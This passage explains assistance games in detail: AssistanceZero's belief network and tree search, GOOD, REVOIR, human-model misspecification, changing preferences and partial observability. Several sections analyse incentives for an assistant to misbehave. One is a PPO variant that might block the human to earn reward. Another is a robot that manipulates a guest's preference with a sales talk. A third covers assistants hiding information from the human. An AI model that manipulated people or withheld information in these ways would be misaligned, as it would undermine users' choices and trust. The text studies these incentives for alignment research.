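The network learns to predict the plan from simulated games in which the program knows the true θ. Training penalises it by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct block. Suppose 70 per cent of the games with a certain history have stone at a certain location. The average penalty is lowest if the network predicts stone with probability 0.7, which is also the answer Bayes' rule would give. A perfectly trained network would therefore match the true belief at each location without using Bayes' rule to calculate it.

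Real training falls short of this. The network tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions. In a small test without that penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

### One planning step

AssistanceZero plans each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which the chess and Go program AlphaZero also uses. Its version resembles POMCP, but uses the network's predictions instead of drawing a hidden state from the belief.

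1. Starting from the real history h, the program picks an assistant action. It balances promising and seldom-tried actions as POMCP does, but also favours those that the network recommends.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the next state from the rules of the game and adds the new events to the history, which becomes h′.
4. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted plan.
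5. It repeats these steps from h′ until it reaches a history that is new to the search. The network reads this history, makes fresh predictions and estimates the reward still to come.
6. The program adds that estimate to the rewards along the path and updates the average for each assistant action on it.

The assistant then chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each one.

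In the fourth step, the program scores the human's action with the predictions for h′ and the assistant's action with the predictions for h. The human's action is evidence about θ, so the program has to take it into account before scoring it. Suppose she places glass where the network had given glass a probability of 0.1. The prediction for h would give her block a score of 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, although she can see the plan and is probably right. The assistant's action is not evidence about θ, for the same reason that it drops out of Bayes' rule, so the program can score it with the prediction for h, which makes the estimate less noisy.

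The search can show that waiting is worthwhile. If p is 0.4, placing stone now earns −0.2 on average. If the human's next action will reveal whether stone is right, the assistant can wait and place it only if it is, which earns 0.4 on average. The search uses the network's prediction after the simulated action, whereas QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will vanish.

### Why PPO learned to do nothing

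Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human that imitated recordings of real players. They compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that does not plan ahead. Each assistant played 1,000 games with houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant (%) |
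|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

PPO could easily build a house if given the plan. Without the plan, it had to learn both what the human wanted and how to act on it from the same reward signal. That signal is noisy because it includes the reward from the human's actions and because a sensible guess can still be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that building loses reward. Even where the plan has a block, placing one of the nine kinds at random earns −0.78 on average, so PPO learned to build almost nothing.

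The best PPO variant had extra training in placing correct blocks and received reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the second change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself. When they also trained this variant to predict the plan, its share of the building fell to 2.8 per cent. Learning to make these predictions was apparently not enough to make PPO work well, which suggests that AssistanceZero's advantage comes from planning with its predictions.

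The search seems to matter mainly during training, when it gives the network better actions to imitate. After training, the network does just as well without it. The network does need memory, because the current grid is a poor substitute for the history. A version of AssistanceZero without memory contributed nothing to the house, even though its network still received every block and which player had last changed each location.

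### From simulated builders to real ones

AssistanceZero looks for a best response to a fixed human model, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose one. They built eight and compared them with their 18 recordings of people building houses. Models that only pursued reward predicted real actions poorly and built far too quickly, finishing 99 to 100 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people. The best imitation model predicted actions well but finished only 41 per cent, probably because its small errors accumulated.

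A combination of the two, in which tree search chooses among actions that are likely under the imitation model, finished 75 per cent and predicted actions almost as well. Such models also produced the best assistants overall. Using the one that Laidlaw and colleagues selected, AssistanceZero reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that learned by imitating human helpers reduced them only to 241.

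Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

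The assistant had practised only with simulated humans but could help real ones, which is encouraging. The comparison with imitation is less informative, because the last stage of the imitation assistant's training used only nine recorded games of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

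### Goals that appear during a conversation

A house plan divides into locations, so a network can give each one its own probabilities, but a request in ordinary language doesn't divide this way. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* proposes "open-universe assistance games", which replace the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

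GOOD, the method that goes with this model, uses a language model to propose sets of goals that fit the conversation so far. It then shows the language model pairs of these sets and prompts it to pick the more likely one. Each set has two scores, α and β, which both start at 1. A clear win adds two to the winner's α, a clear loss adds two to the loser's β, and a tie adds a smaller amount to both sets. GOOD treats a set as likely enough to act on if α/(α + β) is at least 0.85 and the variance of the corresponding beta distribution is at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since α/(α + β) is then 7/8 = 0.875.

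This fraction is an estimated win rate. Unlike a belief, it depends on which rivals are on the list, so a set can score well by beating several bad guesses.

An experiment with 30 multiple-choice questions tested ranking candidates separately from proposing them. When the list contained rephrasings of every answer, including the right one, pairwise comparison ranked a correct version first every time. Asking a language model directly for the most likely goal, or for a probability distribution, succeeded 56 to 63 per cent of the time. But when a language model had to propose the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, no better than answering the question directly. The POMDP has the same weakness if the true reward is missing from Θ, which may happen here just because the language model did not propose it.

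In larger tests on shopping, a household robot and programming, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that tracked no goals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tests included several configurations of GOOD and used language models to simulate the users and grade most of the results.

### Deciding whether to ask

A list of weighted guesses also lets an assistant estimate how useful a question would be. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) fixes a model of the user, which turns the conversation into a POMDP. Its system, REVOIR, prompts a language model for a few hypotheses about the user's intent and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under these hypotheses, reweights them, and estimates how good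 its next action would be. It asks the question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting at once.

In a simulated kitchen where users have hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of them. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six percentage points, but this lead depended on examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, the two were about equal, though REVOIR asked one-eleventh as many questions.

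Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version that valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, it was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. This is expected under the POMDP, because some uncertainty does not affect what the assistant should do. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which tracks a belief about a user's changing state, still aims to reduce uncertainty as well as achieve the conversation's goal.

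REVOIR assumes that it will act immediately after one answer. In the tea-or-coffee problem, such an assistant would stop asking at a belief of 0.8, although a robot that can ask twice should continue up to about 0.84. It would also assign no value to a question that helps only in combination with a later one. In the kitchen test, which used simulated users, REVOIR asked all its questions before starting work, so it could not make the pie crust first and ask about the filling later.

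Robots can use the same idea. *MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that chooses between carrying out an ambiguous instruction and asking a yes-or-no question about, for instance, an object's colour or position. It simplifies the choice by considering only the most likely interpretations, whose combined probability must be at least 90 per cent. The calculation can therefore leave out what the user actually meant.

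Another difficulty is that a language model's stated probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model estimates its probabilities afresh after each imagined answer. Suppose it gives tea a probability of 0.5 and gives both answers equal probability, but would move to 0.9 after "tea" and only to 0.3 after "coffee". The new probabilities average 0.6, whereas Bayes' rule requires them to average the original 0.5. The proof that free information cannot hurt relies on this requirement. When it isn't met, the calculated value of a question can be too high, too low or even negative.

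### Language models without an explicit belief

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how well language models find out what a user wants from conversation alone. A simulated user begins with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the real task is to buy a toy excavator. After talking to the user, the model ranks 15 candidate tasks. On average, 14 models ranked the right task first 22 per cent of the time in shopping, 28 per cent in professional work and 32 per cent in computing tasks. Guessing would succeed 7 per cent of the time.

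GPT-5.4 usually stopped after one or two turns. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which may have hurt their performance. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned more.

When 50 people took the assistant's role in a shopping test, they identified the right product 48 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the best model. The test covered only five products, so the size of this gap is uncertain. In a more revealing follow-up, the models read the conversations that people had conducted, and their median success rate rose from about 25 to 49.5 per cent. The models could draw conclusions from good evidence but were poor at obtaining it.

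Training can improve this. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a model to choose its next question directly from the dialogue history, with the user's intent as the hidden state of a POMDP. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a small model's success rate from 15 to 24 per cent and reduce the share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong from 53 to 19 per cent.

### Whether the summary is sufficient

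AssistanceZero and REVOIR keep the basic structure of the POMDP for a human with fixed habits. They approximate a best response to a modelled human rather than the optimal policy pair, and they lose the guarantee that their summary of the history is sufficient. Training pushes AssistanceZero's memory toward meeting the two conditions for sufficiency, but a network with a low average error can still confuse two histories that call for different actions. GOOD's summary can fail more abruptly, because the program clears its list of goals if the conversation becomes too long for the language model. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* states that it does not claim GOOD is optimal or that its estimates converge.

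Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for repeated games, but these do not fill this gap, because even a running time polynomial in the number of states would be far too long with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. On small problems, researchers can compare a learned summary with the exact belief. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) does this on tasks such as finding a secret word, where a language model learns from a program that keeps an explicit approximate belief. This comparison is impractical for the Minecraft houses, so the main evidence that AssistanceZero's memory is good enough is the assistant's performance.

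## When does the model mislead the robot?

A robot that calculates its belief exactly can still serve the guest badly. The belief follows from a prior, a set of candidate rewards and a model of the human, and a mistake in any of these carries over into the belief. The robot may not notice the mistake, because it uses the same assumptions to work out how certain it should be.

### The true reward is missing from the prior

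If the prior gives the true θ a probability of 0, Bayes' rule can never raise it:

b′(θ) ∝ 0 · π(aᴴ | s, θ) = 0.

Unlike a probability of zero, a tiny probability can grow with evidence. Each "coffee" answer multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 9, so even if the robot starts with odds of a million to one against coffee, seven more "coffee" answers than "tea" answers are enough to make coffee more likely than tea.

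If the true θ is not among the robot's candidates, the robot divides all the probability among wrong ones. Suppose the guest wants cocoa, but the robot considers only tea and coffee. The robot asks 100 times which she would like, and she says "tea" 60 times and "coffee" 40 times. That is 20 more for tea, so the robot's odds in favour of tea are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to 1. Yet under the robot's model, a tea drinker would say "coffee" only about 10 times. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, so the robot can become almost certain of a candidate that fits the evidence badly.

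A simulation in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* showed the same pattern. An assistant helped a simulated person choose which of 100 sights to visit in a day, without knowing her interests or how much she minded paying for admission. It stored its beliefs about her as a limited set of weighted guesses, which could not cover every possible taste. Late in the planning, the assistant had little uncertainty about what she wanted, but its estimates were still far off.

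One remedy is a broad prior, as Russell argued in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Another is to add a catch-all candidate, such as a guest who answers at random. This candidate would fit the cocoa lover's 100 answers about 4 trillion times as well as "tea" does. The robot would then learn that something is wrong with its list, but not that she wants cocoa.

The person in the day-trip simulation had a further protection because the assistant only gave advice. From 18 interactions onward, people with this assistant planned significantly better trips than people with any of the alternatives, most of which acted for them. The paper attributes much of this advantage to the person's freedom to ignore bad suggestions, which protects her only if she recognises them as bad.

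### The human is less reliable than the robot thinks

Suppose the tea-or-coffee robot assumes that the guest's answers are right 90 per cent of the time, but the room is so noisy that they are right only half the time. The robot asks once, serves the drink she names and expects to earn −2 + 8 = 6, but it earns −2 on average, which is worse than serving a drink without asking.

The robot does worse if it demands stronger evidence. A robot that waits for a belief of 0.999 needs three more of one answer than of the other. It expects to ask about 3.7 questions and to serve the wrong drink once in 730 times, but it asks nine questions on average and is wrong half the time, so it earns −18. The contradictory answers are good evidence that the guest is unreliable, but the robot cannot learn this if its model fixes her reliability at 0.9.

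Even free information can hurt a robot whose human model is wrong. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.7 in tea, it averages 4 by serving tea at once. If it asks a free question first, an answer of "coffee" lowers its belief in tea to 0.21, so it serves whichever drink the guest names and averages 0. The proof that free information cannot hurt does not apply here, because it assumes that the human model is correct.

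### Expecting a teacher who is not teaching

A robot may also misjudge whether the human is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two possible mistakes. A literal robot can meet a human who is teaching, or a pragmatic robot can meet one who is not. They prove that the second mistake is never the less harmful one. Writing U for the expected reward of a pair,

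U(teaching human, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teaching human, literal robot) ≥ U(ordinary human, literal robot) ≥ U(ordinary human, pragmatic robot).

The proof has one step for each of the three inequalities. First, the pragmatic robot is the best response to the teaching human, so the literal robot cannot do better with that human. Second, the teaching human, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as the ordinary human does. Third, the literal robot is the best response to the ordinary human, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with that human. The proof holds for any task in which both players share the reward.

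For example, the average rewards in the building game with the wide and tall shapes are as follows when the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is 0.25 and nobody makes random errors.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human who teaches | 1.5 | 2 |
| Human who does not teach | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, which is right three times out of four. The pragmatic robot fails only when an ordinary human wants the tall shape but happens to put her block at the side.

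Milli and Dragan then tested robots on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points when they stepped on it, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The experimenters told the others that another person would learn from their path, and that they would also earn money for that person's points. The robot had to work out from the path which colours were safe.

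As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, so real teachers must differ from simulated ones in some way that affects the robot's performance.

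Part of the explanation may be that some of the people asked to teach did not do so. The teaching model fitted better than the ordinary model for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified.

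A model that predicts people better does not necessarily help the robot infer the reward. Milli and Dragan tried a blend of the teaching and ordinary models, which fitted the recordings much better, but the robot inferred the reward no more accurately. They also construct a small case in which the better predictor gives worse inferences. Restated in terms of drinks, two of three tea drinkers reach for the teapot and one for a mug, while two of six coffee drinkers reach for a mug and four for the grinder. Both models correctly give a tea drinker a 1/3 probability of reaching for a mug. For a coffee drinker, model A correctly gives 1/3 and model B gives 2/3. Suppose the robot considers tea and coffee equally likely beforehand and sees someone reach for a mug. With model A it still considers them equally likely, while with model B it gives coffee a probability of 2/3. Model B's inference is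 better, because two of the three people who reached for a mug wanted coffee.

(The paper prints model B's score for inference with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison, but the claim is correct without it.)

This case depends on a mistaken prior, which treats coffee and tea drinkers as equally common when coffee drinkers are twice as common in this data. Model B's error happens to compensate for that mistake. With the right prior, model A would also give coffee a probability of 2/3. So accurate prediction is still useful, but improving one part of a flawed model does not always improve the robot's conclusions.

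### Why behaviour cannot separate wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a robot cannot learn the human model from observations alone, however many it has. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so includes all of her rationality and biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

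Suppose a guest always asks for tea. She may want tea and be good at getting what she wants. She may want coffee but always ask for the drink she likes less. Or she may have no preference and ask for tea out of habit. All three descriptions predict every request equally well. If the robot has a joint belief over planners and rewards, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all three by the same number, so their ratios stay the same as in the prior.

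The same construction works for any behaviour and any reward function, because some planner always turns that reward into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows the person's policy perfectly, and it still cannot tell which reward is hers. Testing her in more environments need not help, because the contrary coffee lover will still behave like a tea lover.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. Describing a habit-driven guest takes little more than a list of what she does and a reward of zero everywhere. A realistic account also has to describe her wishes and her particular biases, so they argue it will be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward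 takes only a few extra symbols, so the contrary guest is about as simple as the sensible one. The result is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is shortest.

The robot therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot infer from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the POMDP, the human model supplies them. Assuming that a guest names the drink she wants 90 per cent of the time, for example, rules out the contrary coffee lover from the start. People make similar assumptions about one another and, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, often agree on who is being irrational. Designers can start from these shared assumptions, although agreement does not prove them right.

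### Learning the biases as well

With some assumptions in place, a robot can learn about biases and rewards together. Let κ stand for the human's bias. The hidden state then includes both θ and κ, and the update becomes

b′(θ, κ) ∝ b(θ, κ) · π(aᴴ | s, aᴿ, θ, κ),

where aᴿ is the assistant's advice. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* takes this approach. In the day-trip problem, about half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias, meaning that they refused to consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that did not know about this bias might conclude that such a person dislikes museums when they are merely too far away. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether the person had the bias did significantly better than assistants that assumed everyone had it or nobody did.

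In a second test, the simulated person decided how much of each of three products to make each day. She was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand, by an unknown amount. Simulated people earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with the advising assistant. A program that knew the true reward and made all the decisions itself earned 187.6, so the assistant lost very little by having to learn.

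These results come from 75 and 20 simulated runs. In each run, the assistant had the correct general form of the human model and had to learn only which of the listed biases applied and how strongly. The paper says that its experiments did not test an assistant with the wrong human model, and that nobody is likely to have a perfect model of a person. Inferring biases thus replaces one fixed assumption about behaviour with a wider set of possibilities, which must include the true bias. The method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the designers have already excluded planners such as the contrary guest. An accurate model of someone's biases also creates a new danger, because an assistant could use it to exploit that person.

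### A human who does not yet know what she wants

The assistance game assumes that the human knows θ from the start. But someone rearranging a desk or trying unfamiliar teas may still be finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In each round she asks for one of several options, and the robot provides that option or a different one. She then experiences the reward, which the robot cannot see.

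If a person already knows what she likes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most often, and in the long run it will almost always be right. This rule can fail permanently if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose a guest knows one tea well and tries a new one that is better on average, but her first cup is disappointing. From then on she asks for the familiar tea. The robot treats her repeated requests as evidence of a settled taste, although they all rest on that one cup, so neither of them tries the new tea again.

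The robot can avoid this by usually serving the tea she has requested most often and occasionally serving each of the others, less and less often as time passes. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of worse choices then falls to zero, provided she asks most often for the tea that has been best on average so far.

Some people who choose badly alone are easy to help. A guest who follows the rule "win–stay, lose–shift" asks for the same tea again after a good cup and a different one after a bad cup. If one tea is good 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, she drinks the worse tea a fifth of the time, however long she continues. But her next request always shows whether she enjoyed the last cup, so the robot can work out every reward she has received and choose as well as if it had observed them directly. Someone with a more sophisticated rule may choose better alone but reveal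 less about her experiences.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist simulated learners over 50 rounds. Each round had four options, and each choice earned 0 or 1. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the human chooses | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
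| Win–stay, lose–shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal rule (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot wrongly assumed that the human knew her preferences, she did worse than with no help in four of the five cases. The robot also lowered the near-optimal learner's reward even when it had the right model, because its training was only approximate and she had little to gain from help. Robots that assumed the wrong kind of learning sometimes did harm too, but a robot trained with the learner in the first row helped all four weaker learners. That learner is therefore a reasonable default when the designers are unsure how the human learns.

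All the humans in these experiments were simple programs, and the options stayed the same from round to round, so the results are weak evidence of how much a robot would help real people. Chan and colleagues note that the best response to a human who learns by a fixed rule is still the solution of a POMDP, but the hidden state includes θ and the human's internal state, such as how much she has enjoyed each tea so far. A belief about θ alone is no longer enough, because two guests with the same taste but different experiences will ask for different things.

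### Preferences that change

A person's taste can also change. If it changes by itself, the robot needs only one more step in its calculation. Let D(θ′ | θ) be the probability that her parameter moves from θ to θ′ between rounds. Before it uses the next observation, the robot replaces its belief with

b̃(θ′) = Σ D(θ′ | θ) · b(θ), summed over θ,

and then applies Bayes' rule as usual. This is the extra step from the general POMDP rule that a fixed θ made unnecessary. The belief is still a sufficient statistic, but old evidence now loses its force.

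Suppose the guest has answered "tea" ten more times than "coffee". A robot that assumes her preference is fixed then has odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of tea. If she switches to coffee, it needs ten more "coffee" answers than "tea" answers to return to 50–50. If the robot instead expects her preference to switch between rounds with probability 0.1, its belief that she prefers tea settles at about 0.986 after a long run of "tea", and a single "coffee" lowers it to 0.47. This robot adapts faster, but it has to keep asking, and if her taste is stable, it reacts too strongly to occasional wrong answers.

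A robot that can change what the human wants is much harder to deal with. The mathematics changes only slightly, from D(θ′ | θ) to D(θ′ | θ, aᴿ), but the designers now have to decide which of her preferences counts. Suppose the reward is 6 for serving tea to a tea lover, because tea takes longer to make, and 10 for serving coffee to a coffee lover. The guest wants tea, but the robot can give a sales talk, with a reward of −1, that is certain to turn her into a coffee lover. If the reward uses her current preference, the sales talk followed by coffee gives −1 + 10 = 9, so the robot persuades her. If the reward uses her original preference and a wrong drink still gives −10, the same behaviour gives −11, so the robot serves tea.

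Always using the original preference does not work in general, because the robot would keep serving tea to someone who has truly stopped liking it. A POMDP can represent either the original preference or the new one, but solving it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a partial test. They define manipulation as pushing a person into situations where her behaviour serves her own reward function very badly. This would cover a robot that offers her expensive things when she is tired. But the test measures her behaviour against her reward function, so it does not settle what to do when the robot changes that function. Forbidding all influence would go too far, because Chan and colleagues' robot helps partly by introducing people to options they would not have tried. A guest who discovers that she likes coffee may make the same requests as a guest whom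 the robot has talked into liking it, so a robot that sees only behaviour may be unable to tell them apart.

### When each player sees only part of the world

In the standard game, both players see the whole world state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives the human and the assistant separate observations, which depend on the new state and on both players' actions. The assistant may now know something the human does not, so the compact reduction to a POMDP no longer works, and finding an optimal policy pair is again as hard as solving a general two-agent Dec-POMDP.

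An assistant can now also affect what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given her more information. One observation gives more information than another if she could reproduce the second from the first, adding random noise if necessary, but not the first from the second.

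Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant that shares the human's goals must sometimes hide information from her, even if she also plays optimally. Suppose the robot has noticed that the milk is sour but cannot speak. It can leave the label on a tea tin facing the guest or turn it away. Without the label she may pick the wrong tea, which lowers the reward by 0.5 on average, while sour milk would lower it by 10. If the two have agreed that a turned tin means "no milk", the robot should turn it, hiding the label to warn her about the milk.

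Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with the theorem that free information cannot hurt by considering the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. They prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. In the example, a guest who knows the agreement learns something about the milk from the tin whichever way it faces.

She does have to know the agreement. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. The interference makes her less certain but not wrong, so they avoid calling it deception. The result also holds if she has only a calibrated prior over the policies the assistant might follow. But few users of a real system know even that much, and a guest who sees the turned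 tin without knowing the agreement will pour the sour milk.

The robot can have a different reason to interfere if the human considers only the immediate result of each choice. Suppose a guest cares about either the flavour or the size of biscuits, and the robot will later order a large supply for her. Today the plain biscuit is both tastier and bigger than the chocolate one, so with full information she would choose it in either case, and the robot would not learn which she cares about. If the robot hides a note about today's flavours, a guest who cares about flavour will choose chocolate, which is usually tastier, and one who cares about size will still choose plain, so the robot can infer her preference from her choice. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the robot what she wants, so designers can remove it by giving her a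 good way to communicate.

Human error can also give the robot an incentive to hide information. Suppose coffee is better than tea by either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and the guest is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If she knows the difference, she chooses coffee 73 per cent of the time when it is 1 and almost always when it is 9, so she gains 4.86 on average compared with always drinking tea. If she knows only that the average difference is 5, she chooses coffee 99 per cent of the time and gains 4.97. Coffee is the right choice in every case, but knowing the exact difference makes her more likely to choose tea by mistake. The benefit of hiding it is small and depends entirely on the Boltzmann formula accurately describing how she errs. A robot with the wrong human model could withhold useful facts because it wrongly calculates that this helps her.

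Emmons and colleagues also measured the trade-off in an experimental model and found that an assistant has a stronger incentive to interfere when it has more private information to pass on.

### When one number is not enough

Every version of the game so far gives each outcome a single number. This implies that the human can rank any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that people often have several conflicting utilities, and that some pairs of options are incomparable for them.

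In the paper's model, a person who has to choose anyway combines two utilities, ν₁ and ν₂, into wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂, where the weight w varies from one choice to the next. For example, tea may be better than coffee by 4 for taste (ν₁) and worse by 4 for keeping her awake (ν₂). She then chooses tea whenever w is above 0.5. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she chooses each drink half the time. A robot that assumes a single utility will wrongly conclude that she is indifferent or careless.

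A small improvement to the tea distinguishes her from someone with a single utility. Suppose a better tea improves on the ordinary one by 0.2 for both taste and alertness. She will always choose it over the ordinary tea, since it is better in both respects, but she will choose it over coffee only 52.5 per cent of the time. If she had a single utility, with ordinary tea and coffee exactly equal, the better tea would beat both by the same margin. With the same amount of noise in every choice, she would then choose it equally often in both comparisons, so this model cannot produce both percentages.

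The mistake can affect whether a robot defers. In the paper's version of the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never does best by deferring to a human who seems to make random errors. A perfectly consistent person can seem to make such errors when forced to choose. The paper also criticises the preference data that developers use to train language models, because raters usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the answers are incomparable.

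Its remedy is to let people decline to choose and to have the robot learn several utilities at once. In one example, a program recovers two hidden utilities from 100 simulated choices, except for differences in scale that don't affect the choices. The robot then treats one action as dominating another only if it is better for every utility. No other action dominates deferring to a rational human.

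This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because many actions can be undominated at once. Under the paper's approach, a robot facing incomparable actions remains undecided and does nothing. In the tea-or-coffee problem, doing nothing also has a downside. Methods for solving POMDPs have the same difficulty, because they depend on finding the plan with the highest value, and there may be no highest value when some values cannot be compared.

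If the guest had one true weight w that the robot didn't know, the ordinary POMDP could handle the conflict by including w in θ. The robot would learn w from her choices and maximise the weighted sum. But if she has no settled weight, the robot's belief has no true value of w to converge on, and a robot that acts on its average estimate makes a trade-off that she has never made.
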